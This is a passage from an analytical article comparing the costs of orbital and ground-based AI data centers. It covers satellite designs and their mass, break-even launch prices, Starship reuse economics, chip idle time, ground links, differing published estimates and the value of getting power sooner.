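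Inference avoids the problem if the model fits on one satellite, which then needs only a link to the ground. Turyshev assumes a laser link of 200 gigabits a second, with a ground station in view a fifth of the time and four stations that each have clear skies half the time. After other losses, the link averages about 26 gigabits a second.

Turyshev considers interactive services poor candidates for orbit because they need fast responses and a lot of data. That is true of a service that constantly reads large files stored on Earth, but much less so of a chatbot. In the satellite design by Gaalema and colleagues, a kilowatt-hour produces about a million tokens, which is a few megabytes of text. A 120-kilowatt satellite uses a kilowatt-hour in 30 seconds, and Turyshev's link could carry nearly 100 gigabytes in that time.

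Video needs far more bandwidth. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) allows 20 gigabits a second for a 2-megawatt center that handles text, audio and video. At that rate, a 120-kilowatt satellite would need 1.2 gigabits a second, which it could handle easily. A million of them would need 1,200 terabits a second, 12 times the paper's estimate for a Starlink network of about 5,000 satellites. SpaceX would have to expand its links to the ground along with its computing.

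### Three designs and their weight

Most plans, including SpaceX's, give each satellite separate solar panels, computers and radiators. Spacecraft engineers are familiar with this arrangement, but it needs pumps, pipes and cables to move heat and power between the parts.

Gaalema and colleagues combine the solar cells, chips and radiator in one panel. Solar cells cover the front, the chips sit behind them, and the back is a thin, sealed chamber containing a little water. The water evaporates where the chips heat it, condenses on cooler parts of the chamber and returns through a wick, so the panel needs no pump. The whole back face radiates the heat. Because it is as large as the front, it can work at about 35 °C, which lets the chips run cool and use less energy. A 16-megawatt satellite would consist of 16,000 such panels in a strip 20 meters wide and 2.2 kilometers long. The strip would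 be rolled up to fit into a single Starship.

Bargatin and colleagues propose hanging thousands of small computers on a vertical chain at least several kilometers long. Gravity pulls harder on the lower end, while the upper end tends to swing outward, so the chain stays taut without a rigid frame. The solar panels form a shallow V that sunlight keeps pointed at the Sun. Three parallel tethers keep a single cut from severing the chain. The researchers chose an altitude of 1,600 kilometers to avoid the Earth's shadow all year. The chips there would receive 1,000 rads a year, even behind about 20 millimeters of water and aluminum. If the chain stopped responding, it could take about 30 years to fall back to Earth.

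| Design | Mass per kilowatt | Mass at 120 kilowatts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate panels and radiators (Turyshev) | 34–59 kilograms | 4.1–7.1 tons |
| Starlink V2 Mini, with no AI computer (Agüera y Arcas and colleagues) | 21 kilograms | 2.5 tons |
| Musk's figure of 100 kilowatts per ton | 10 kilograms | 1.2 tons |
| Combined panels (Gaalema and colleagues) | 9.4 kilograms | 1.1 tons |
| Tethered chain (Bargatin and colleagues) | 5 kilograms | 0.6 tons |

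The lighter designs rely on parts that do not exist yet. Nvidia's orbital computer is supposed to weigh about half a ton, or more than 4 kilograms per kilowatt at 120 kilowatts. Bargatin and colleagues allow 5 kilograms per kilowatt for everything. The solar panels and radiator take 3.5 of those, which leaves 1.5 for the computer, its shield and the rest of the structure. Gaalema and colleagues assume custom versions of every component.

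Much of the disagreement comes from the solar panels. Turyshev assumes 100 watts per kilogram, in line with existing spacecraft, while Gaalema and colleagues hope for about 500. If the panels Gaalema and colleagues hope for worked in Turyshev's design, together with Forethought's lighter radiators and Turyshev's lowest allowances for everything else, the total would be about 16 kilograms per kilowatt. Reaching Musk's figure of 10 would require cutting more mass, perhaps by merging parts as Gaalema and colleagues propose.

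### Firm limits and engineering problems

Physics sets a minimum size for an orbital data center with a given amount of power. Generating a gigawatt would take 0.73 square kilometers of solar panels with perfect cells, and takes about 2.7 square kilometers with cells that are 27 percent efficient. Radiators at 60 °C add at least 0.8 square kilometers. Cheaper rockets and better chips won't change the sunlight or the law of radiation, but more efficient chips would do more computing with each gigawatt. Divided among more than 8,000 satellites, these areas are achievable with existing methods, since SpaceX already builds Starlink satellites with about 100 square meters of panel each.

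Cooling is a manageable engineering problem, though not the free benefit that Musk described. Radiation in low orbit is also manageable with shielding and error correction, at least for inference. Slow links between satellites are the main obstacle to training. Faster laser links could remove much of that obstacle, but the speed of light limits how far the delay between distant satellites can be reduced.

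Chip failures and weight are the most serious engineering problems for inference. Operators can launch spare chips, but the spares also need panels and radiators. Regulators have cleared 145 Starship launches a year. If each carried 100 tons, together they would put between 0.25 and 0.43 gigawatts of computing into orbit at Turyshev's weights, or 1.45 gigawatts at Musk's 10 kilograms per kilowatt.

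## When would computing in orbit cost less than on the ground?

Much of an orbital data center's cost depends on its weight, because the operator pays to launch every kilogram. The break-even launch price is the price per kilogram at which a kilowatt of computing costs the same in orbit as on the ground. Most published estimates put it between $50 and $250 per kilogram, while the cheapest list price today is about $1,500. The estimates include different things, so this section first builds the comparison from its parts.

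### What each side pays for

Both sides buy chips. On the ground, the operator also pays for a building with power and cooling equipment, and then for electricity. In orbit the sunlight is free, but the operator pays for the satellite, its launch, replacements for hardware that fails or goes out of date, and links to the ground. If chips cost the same and do the same work in both places, they cancel out, and the break-even launch price is

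L = (E + B − S − X) / m

E is the cost of electricity, B the building's share of the cost, S the cost of the satellite without its chips, and X the other costs that orbit adds, such as ground links and spares. All four are in dollars per kilowatt of computing over five years. The mass in kilograms per kilowatt is m.

In an illustrative calculation, a kilowatt of computing that runs nonstop for five years uses 43,800 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $2,630 at 6 cents each. A satellite would avoid that electricity bill, but if it weighed 10 kilograms per kilowatt, Musk's figure, a launch price of about $263 a kilogram would cancel the saving. Cooling and power losses raise the bill on the ground, and if they added 20 percent, the break-even launch price would be about $315 a kilogram.

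Building the satellite adds to the cost of launching it. *The $200/kg Threshold* (2026), an independent cost analysis, allows $8,000 per kilowatt for everything around the computer, including solar panels, batteries, radiators and propulsion. This figure is a guess, since nobody has built such a system. It applies to a design weighing 41.4 kilograms per kilowatt, which works out at $193 per kilogram. At that rate, a design weighing 10 kilograms per kilowatt would cost $1,930 per kilowatt to build, leaving $70 per kilogram for launch. A very light satellite would probably cost more per kilogram to build, so less than $70 may be left.

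The cost of constructing a data center on the ground makes orbit more competitive. *The $200/kg Threshold* cites the property company JLL for typical construction costs of $10,000 to $14,000 per kilowatt, excluding land and computers. A building that costs $12,000 per kilowatt and lasts 20 years adds $3,000 per kilowatt to the cost of each five-year period on the ground.

The price of power varies too. Industrial users in California pay about 21 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?* (Tomaswick, 2026). The table shows the formula's results for these values, with X set to zero.

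| Case | Mass per kilowatt | Power price | Satellite cost per kilowatt | Break-even launch price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity against launch only | 10 kg | 6 cents | not counted | $263 |
| With the satellite | 10 kg | 6 cents | $1,930 | $70 |
| With the satellite and the building | 10 kg | 6 cents | $1,930 | $370 |
| Heavier satellite, with the building | 41.4 kg | 6 cents | $8,000 | none |
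| Heavier satellite, with the building, in California | 41.4 kg | 21 cents | $8,000 | $101 |

With electricity at 6 cents, the heavier satellite would cost more than the ground center even if launches were free, because it costs more to build than the ground center's building and electricity combined.

The table leaves out interest, which would favor orbit slightly because a building has to be financed for 20 years and a satellite for only five. At 7 percent a year, the $370 in the third case would rise to about $490, but the heavier satellite would still cost more than computing on the ground at 6 cents.

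### What a launch costs

Turyshev calculates a Falcon 9 launch cost of about $3,360 a kilogram from SpaceX's published price of $74 million for up to 22,000 kilograms. *The $200/kg Threshold* uses a list price of $69.75 million and gets $3,170. Both figures assume a full load, so a customer whose satellite uses only part of the capacity pays more per kilogram. The larger Falcon Heavy costs $1,520 a kilogram with a full load. A small company that shares a rocket pays $350,000 for the first 50 kilograms and $7,000 for each additional kilogram.

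Launching even a satellite as light as 10 kilograms per kilowatt would cost $33,600 per kilowatt at the Falcon 9 price, more than its AI chips would cost. At Starship's target price of $185 a kilogram, the same launch would cost $1,850 per kilowatt.

Whether Starship can launch cheaply enough for computing in orbit to cost less than on the ground depends mainly on how often SpaceX can fly each rocket. Forethought assumes that a complete Starship costs $90 million to build.

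| How SpaceX uses Starship | Cost per flight | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Throws away both stages | $95 million | $475 |
| Flies the booster 10 times, the upper stage once | $41 million | $228 |
| Flies both stages 10 times | $14 million | $93 |
| Flies both stages 25 times | $7.6 million | $51 |
| Flies both stages 100 times | $2.9 million | $19 |

The last three rows assume a payload of 150 tons. The current version should carry 100 tons when reused, which would raise the cost per kilogram from $93 to $140 and from $51 to $76. At 100 tons, SpaceX could reach its target of $185 a kilogram by flying each stage about seven times, if each flight also cost $5 million in operations and repairs. That seems achievable for a company that has flown one Falcon booster 33 times, although it has not yet flown any Starship upper stage to orbit twice. Propellant and ground operations keep the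 cost from falling below about $13 a kilogram.

These are SpaceX's costs, and its customers will pay more. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a Starship launch could cost SpaceX less than $60 a kilogram if the company used the rocket's main components ten times. At a profit margin of 75 percent, the highest estimate of SpaceX's current margin, a customer would pay nearly $250 a kilogram. SpaceX could therefore break even years before Starcloud or any other company that has to buy launches.

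### Chips cost far more than electricity

Forethought estimates that the computing hardware for a gigawatt costs $25.6 billion, or $25,600 per kilowatt. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* estimates $12 billion to $20 billion. This hardware costs roughly five to ten times as much as the electricity it uses in five years at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Small losses of computing time can therefore cancel the whole saving on power. At Forethought's price, a kilowatt of chips costs $5,120 a year over five years of use, while the electricity costs $526 a year. Suppose the chips sit unused for six months while technicians build them into a satellite, launch it and check it. If they become outdated on the same date as chips on the ground, they have four and a half years of use left, at $5,690 a year. The extra $570 a year is more than the electricity would have cost. Ten percent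 more idle time in orbit would have the same effect, whether from overheating, a lost connection or a lack of customers.

The same arithmetic applies on the ground when chips sit in a warehouse because the building has no power. Waiting six months costs the company more than a year of electricity would, even at nearly twice the usual price.

When chips fail in orbit, the solar panels and radiators that served them also go unused. To account for this, Forethought adds about 40 percent to an orbital operator's five-year spending on launches and other equipment, though it assumes computing hardware costs the same in orbit as on the ground.

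Robots could keep the panels in use by replacing failed or outdated computers. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) estimates that robots servicing a one-megawatt cluster with about 200 exchangeable computers would carry out roughly 400 operations a year, more than 80 percent of them planned upgrades. Servicing equipment would raise the cluster's mass to between 50 and 75 kilograms per kilowatt, and the cluster would need about 6.6 tons of supplies a year. At $200 a kilogram, launching those supplies would cost $1,320 per kilowatt each year, two and a half times the cost of supplying a kilowatt of electricity on the ground for a year. The launch price would have to fall to about $80 a kilogram for the two costs to be equal.

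In his newest paper, which Tomaswick describes, Turyshev finds that replacing only the computers every four years would cut the mass of cargo by 43 percent compared with replacing whole satellites. The cost of each completed calculation would fall by only 10 percent, because the operator would still have to buy new processors and memory. If the operator replaced only the AI chips, the old memory and network parts would limit the new chips, so the satellite would do 17 percent less computing than one with a completely new computer, and each calculation would cost 15 percent more.

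### Links to the ground

The cost of moving data depends on how much the customer needs to move and how many satellites share the equipment. Turyshev's May paper puts the cost of an optical ground station at $5 million to $50 million. If each station had clear skies half the time, independently of the others, an operator would need seven to have at least one available 99 percent of the time. Seven stations would cost $35 million to $350 million, which for a one-megawatt cluster is at least $35,000 per kilowatt, more than the chips cost. For a one-gigawatt constellation, the same seven stations would cost only $35 to $350 per kilowatt, though it would probably need more of them to carry its traffic.

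A smaller company could pay to use another company's network. At one cent a gigabyte, moving 15 gigabytes for every kilowatt-hour of computing would cost about $1,310 per kilowatt a year, two and a half times as much as electricity at 6 cents a kilowatt-hour. For a chatbot that exchanged a few megabytes of text per kilowatt-hour, data transfer would cost less than a dollar per kilowatt a year.

### Why the published estimates differ

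Barclays published a much more pessimistic estimate after SpaceX's listing in June. *巴克莱：太空数据中心成本是地面三倍* (董静, 2026) reports the findings of Barclays analyst Brendan Lynch, which the table compares with the other main estimates.

| Estimate | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, November 2025 | Launch with electricity | Roughly equal at $200 a kilogram, possible by the mid-2030s |
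| Turyshev, May 2026 | Launch and satellite with the building | Launch and satellite may cost $250–1,000 a kilogram together |
| Forethought, May 2026 | All costs over five years | Roughly equal at $100 a kilogram, in 2029–2031 if Starship stays on schedule |
| Barclays, June 2026 | Building and running a data center for five years | Orbit costs more than three times as much and is no threat for 10 years |
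| *The $200/kg Threshold*, September 2026 | Launch and satellite with the building | Orbit competes widely at about $50–150 a kilogram |
| Turyshev's newest paper, in Tomaswick, November 2026 | Orbital and ground data centers as a whole | Orbit costs 19–29 percent more even at $100 a kilogram |

Google's estimate of $200 per kilogram for launch leaves out most of the costs of computing in orbit, though it is often taken as the price at which orbit becomes cheaper. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculated that, at that price, launching a satellite like today's Starlinks would cost about $810 per kilowatt for each year it worked. US data centers spend between $570 and $3,000 a year on power for each kilowatt. The comparison excludes the cost of the satellite, its chips and the building on the ground, and the researchers wrote that it was not a full economic analysis. Google Research's *Exploring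 a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* makes this less clear by comparing energy bills with the cost of "launching and operating" a data center in space.

The date also depends on how much SpaceX launches. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that the company's lowest price had fallen by about 20 percent each time the total mass it had launched doubled. Nine more such cuts would bring Falcon Heavy's price of $1,520 per kilogram down to about $200. To reach that price by 2035, SpaceX would have to launch roughly 370,000 more tons, or about 180 Starships a year carrying 200 tons each. That is more flights than regulators have cleared so far and twice the payload of the current rocket. If SpaceX launched about 70 percent less mass, the price would fall only to $300. A study of 4,405 launches since 1960, cited in *The $200/kg Threshold*, found a similar average decline of 21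 percent per doubling. But prices fell in jumps when new rockets arrived, so a smooth curve is a poor guide to the price in any particular year. Deutsche Bank, which forecasts that costs will be nearly equal "well into the 2030s", assumes about the same pace as Google.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about the cost of the data center building. Turyshev assumes in a May paper that power and cooling infrastructure on the ground costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. A satellite weighing 40 kilograms per kilowatt could match that if building and launching it cost a total of $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. Subtracting $193 per kilogram for building the satellite leaves $57 to $807 for launch.

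This comparison counts the full price of the building as a saving, even though the building will outlast the satellite. Turyshev does note that a short life in orbit makes the limit stricter. If the building lasts 20 years and the satellite works for five, only a quarter of the building's cost should count. The allowance then falls to between $60 and $250 a kilogram, plus about $65 for the electricity the satellite saves. At the low end of his range of building costs, nothing would be left to pay for the launch.

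*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* makes orbit look better by assuming an expensive building and a light satellite. It puts the cost of building a gigawatt data center at $35 billion to $60 billion, of which only $12 billion to $20 billion is for computers. Launching 10,000 tons at $200 a kilogram would cost only $2 billion, but that weight is based on Musk's figure of 10 kilograms per kilowatt, and the $2 billion does not cover the satellites themselves.

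Forethought seems to expect satellites to weigh about four times as much per kilowatt as Musk does. In its slower scenario, 1,095 Starship launches put 4 gigawatts into orbit in 2031. At 150 tons a launch, that is about 41 kilograms per kilowatt, close to Turyshev's figure.

Barclays finds a large cost gap partly because it assumes that satellites need radiation-hardened chips, which it describes as very expensive and more than 100 times slower than ordinary ones. Starcloud has run an ordinary Nvidia chip in orbit, and Google's chip withstood more than a five-year dose of radiation in a proton beam, so the assumption is probably wrong for low-flying satellites with good shielding. Barclays may also be comparing unlike costs. It estimates a five-year cost of $51 billion per gigawatt in orbit and $16 billion on the ground, but $16 billion would not cover even the computing hardware at Forethought's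 price. If the ground figure leaves out chips and the orbital figure includes them, much of the difference disappears.

Forethought's own totals show limited savings from computing in orbit. It expects a gigawatt to cost $37.6 billion over five years on the ground with a grid connection. In orbit, it would cost $48.2 billion at a launch price of $250 a kilogram, $35.0 billion at $100 with somewhat lighter equipment, and $30.3 billion at $50 with much lighter equipment. The $100 case saves 7 percent, which a little extra idle time would cancel. Computing hardware accounts for $25.6 billion of every total, so even free satellites and launches would save only about a third.

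Turyshev's newest estimate is less favorable to orbit at the same launch price of $100 a kilogram. Tomaswick reports that orbit would match the ground at that price only if electricity cost around 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than three times what data centers pay in Texas. The two results are consistent, since a rise from 7.5 to 25 cents adds nearly $7,700 per kilowatt over five years, about 20 percent of Forethought's total for a data center on the grid.

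The difference from Forethought probably comes largely from replacing computers. According to Tomaswick, one gigawatt would need 12,000 tons of new computers every year, or about 120 Starship flights at 100 tons each. This equals 12 kilograms per kilowatt each year, nearly twice the 6.6 kilograms in Turyshev's August paper. At Musk's figure for satellite mass, replacing the complete satellites every five years would take 2,000 tons a year.

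Of these estimates, Forethought's $100 is the most useful because it covers nearly all the costs and assumes ordinary chips. But it also assumes lighter equipment than anyone has flown, and Turyshev's work suggests the break-even price may be lower.

### Three thousand launches a year

One common estimate is that SpaceX would need about 3,000 Starship launches a year to maintain a million satellites. If each satellite lasts five years, SpaceX would have to replace 200,000 a year, or about 67 per launch. If each Starship carries 100 tons, each satellite could weigh about 1.5 tons. The table uses different weights for a 120-kilowatt satellite.

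| Weight of one satellite | Satellites per launch | Launches a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 tons (Musk's 10 kilograms per kilowatt) | 83 | 2,400 |
| 1.5 tons | 67 | 3,000 |
| 4.1 tons (Turyshev's lightest) | 24 | 8,300 |
| 7.1 tons (Turyshev's heaviest) | 14 | 14,300 |

The estimate is therefore about right if SpaceX nearly achieves Musk's figure for satellite weight, and much too low otherwise. Space inside the rocket may also limit how many satellites fit on each flight. The first two Starships to reach orbit each carried 26 Starlink V3 satellites, which weighed about two tons apiece and used only half of the planned payload. With 26 AI satellites per flight, SpaceX would need 7,700 launches a year, or 21 a day. A later Starship that carried 200 tons could halve the numbers in the table if the satellites fit.

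Musk has forecast one flight a day within about a year. At 1.2 tons per satellite, that rate could maintain a fleet of roughly 150,000 satellites with a total of 18 gigawatts of computing, but only if SpaceX used every flight for them and launched no Starlink internet satellites.

At $185 a kilogram, 3,000 full launches a year would cost about $55 billion. SpaceX could pay for that from the sales of a busy 120-gigawatt constellation, but it would have to build the rockets and launch pads before the constellation earned much. Starship also has to fly often to become cheap, and SpaceX will fly it that often only if it has enough satellites to launch. Demand for orbital computing could create the need for those satellites, as Musk hopes, but the early ones would have to launch before the price fell.

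### Paying more to start sooner

Supporters of orbital data centers can accept all these calculations and still reasonably argue that expensive computing in 2029 may be worth more to an AI company than cheap computing in 2034, because the company earns nothing from chips it cannot switch on.

Power on the ground can take a long time to arrive. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, report that companies wait more than five years for a grid connection in some US regions and four to seven years for a new gas turbine. Transformers and circuit breakers often have backlogs of several years. Space Daily's *In parts of Britain and North America, securing the power* (2026) puts the wait for power at 5 to 15 years for new data centers in the places with the worst delays. The International Energy Agency, cited in *The $200/kg Threshold*,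 puts the average queue in Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin at 7 to 10 years, though a company can build a data center in one to three. Barclays found that almost half of 16 gigawatts of planned US capacity had run into obstacles, including local opposition, and that only 5 gigawatts were under construction.

The value of a head start depends on what computing earns. Forethought's most expensive orbital case costs $10,600 more per kilowatt than a data center on the grid. If a year of computing is worth a fifth of the price of the chips, the satellites have to start about two years earlier to make up the difference. But SpaceX's chief financial officer said in August that new equipment was earning back its cost in less than a year. At that rate, a kilowatt brings in at least $25,600 a year, and a head start of five months would be enough. Starting earlier can therefore outweigh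 all the cost differences calculated above, as long as computing stays this scarce.

A company on the ground, however, can avoid waiting for the grid by building its own solar farm and batteries. An earlier study cited by Newkirk and colleagues expected this to take about two years, including permits. Newkirk and colleagues compared this option with gas turbines and a grid connection across the continental United States, adding the value of the computing lost during construction to the cost of each. Solar power with batteries, wired to supply direct current, was cheapest in 85 percent of locations, or 55 percent if gas plants became available sooner.

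To save time, orbital computing therefore has to be available in less than about two years. A company that started on an off-grid solar data center now could finish it around the end of 2028. SpaceX expects to launch its first AI satellite in late 2027 but probably cannot offer much capacity before 2029, so on present schedules its customers would not get that capacity any sooner.

The study by Newkirk and colleagues also contains the best long-run argument for orbit, which is that off-grid solar power on the ground is expensive. They found that using direct current saves an average of 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 18 percent, which implies that the power still costs about 41 cents. At that price, five years of electricity cost about $18,000 per kilowatt. Even the 41-kilogram satellite from the first table would then break even at a launch price of about $310 per kilogram, well above SpaceX's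 target. So if AI companies used up the good grid connections and turbines, computing would cost less in orbit than on off-grid solar if Starship reached that target.

But 41 cents is a national average, and a developer can choose a sunny place where power costs less. Forethought expects off-grid data centers to be much cheaper. Its more expensive design, which has enough batteries to run without gas, would cost about 11 cents per kilowatt-hour more than a grid-connected center. That would lower the break-even launch price to about $60. Its cheaper design, which uses gas as a backup, would cost slightly less than a grid-connected center. The case for orbit depends heavily on whether companies can keep finding sunny land, batteries and gas. Those are easier to find in Texas than around London or Dublin, although much AI work for European customers could run in Texas.

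Scale is also a problem for the speed argument. Turyshev calculates from government projections that US data centers' average power use will grow by 3.4 to 9.2 gigawatts a year between 2023 and 2028. The Starship launches that regulators have cleared could add at most about 1.45 gigawatts a year, and only if Musk's weight figure is right. Space Daily also distinguishes getting a few servers to a launch pad before a project on the ground gets its power from matching the output of a very large data center.

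The extra value of getting computing sooner would also shrink during a satellite's life. A satellite launched in 2029 would work until about 2034, by which time many of the turbines and grid connections companies are waiting for today should be in service. Its owner would have to earn back the higher price in the first few years, before cheaper computing became available on the ground.
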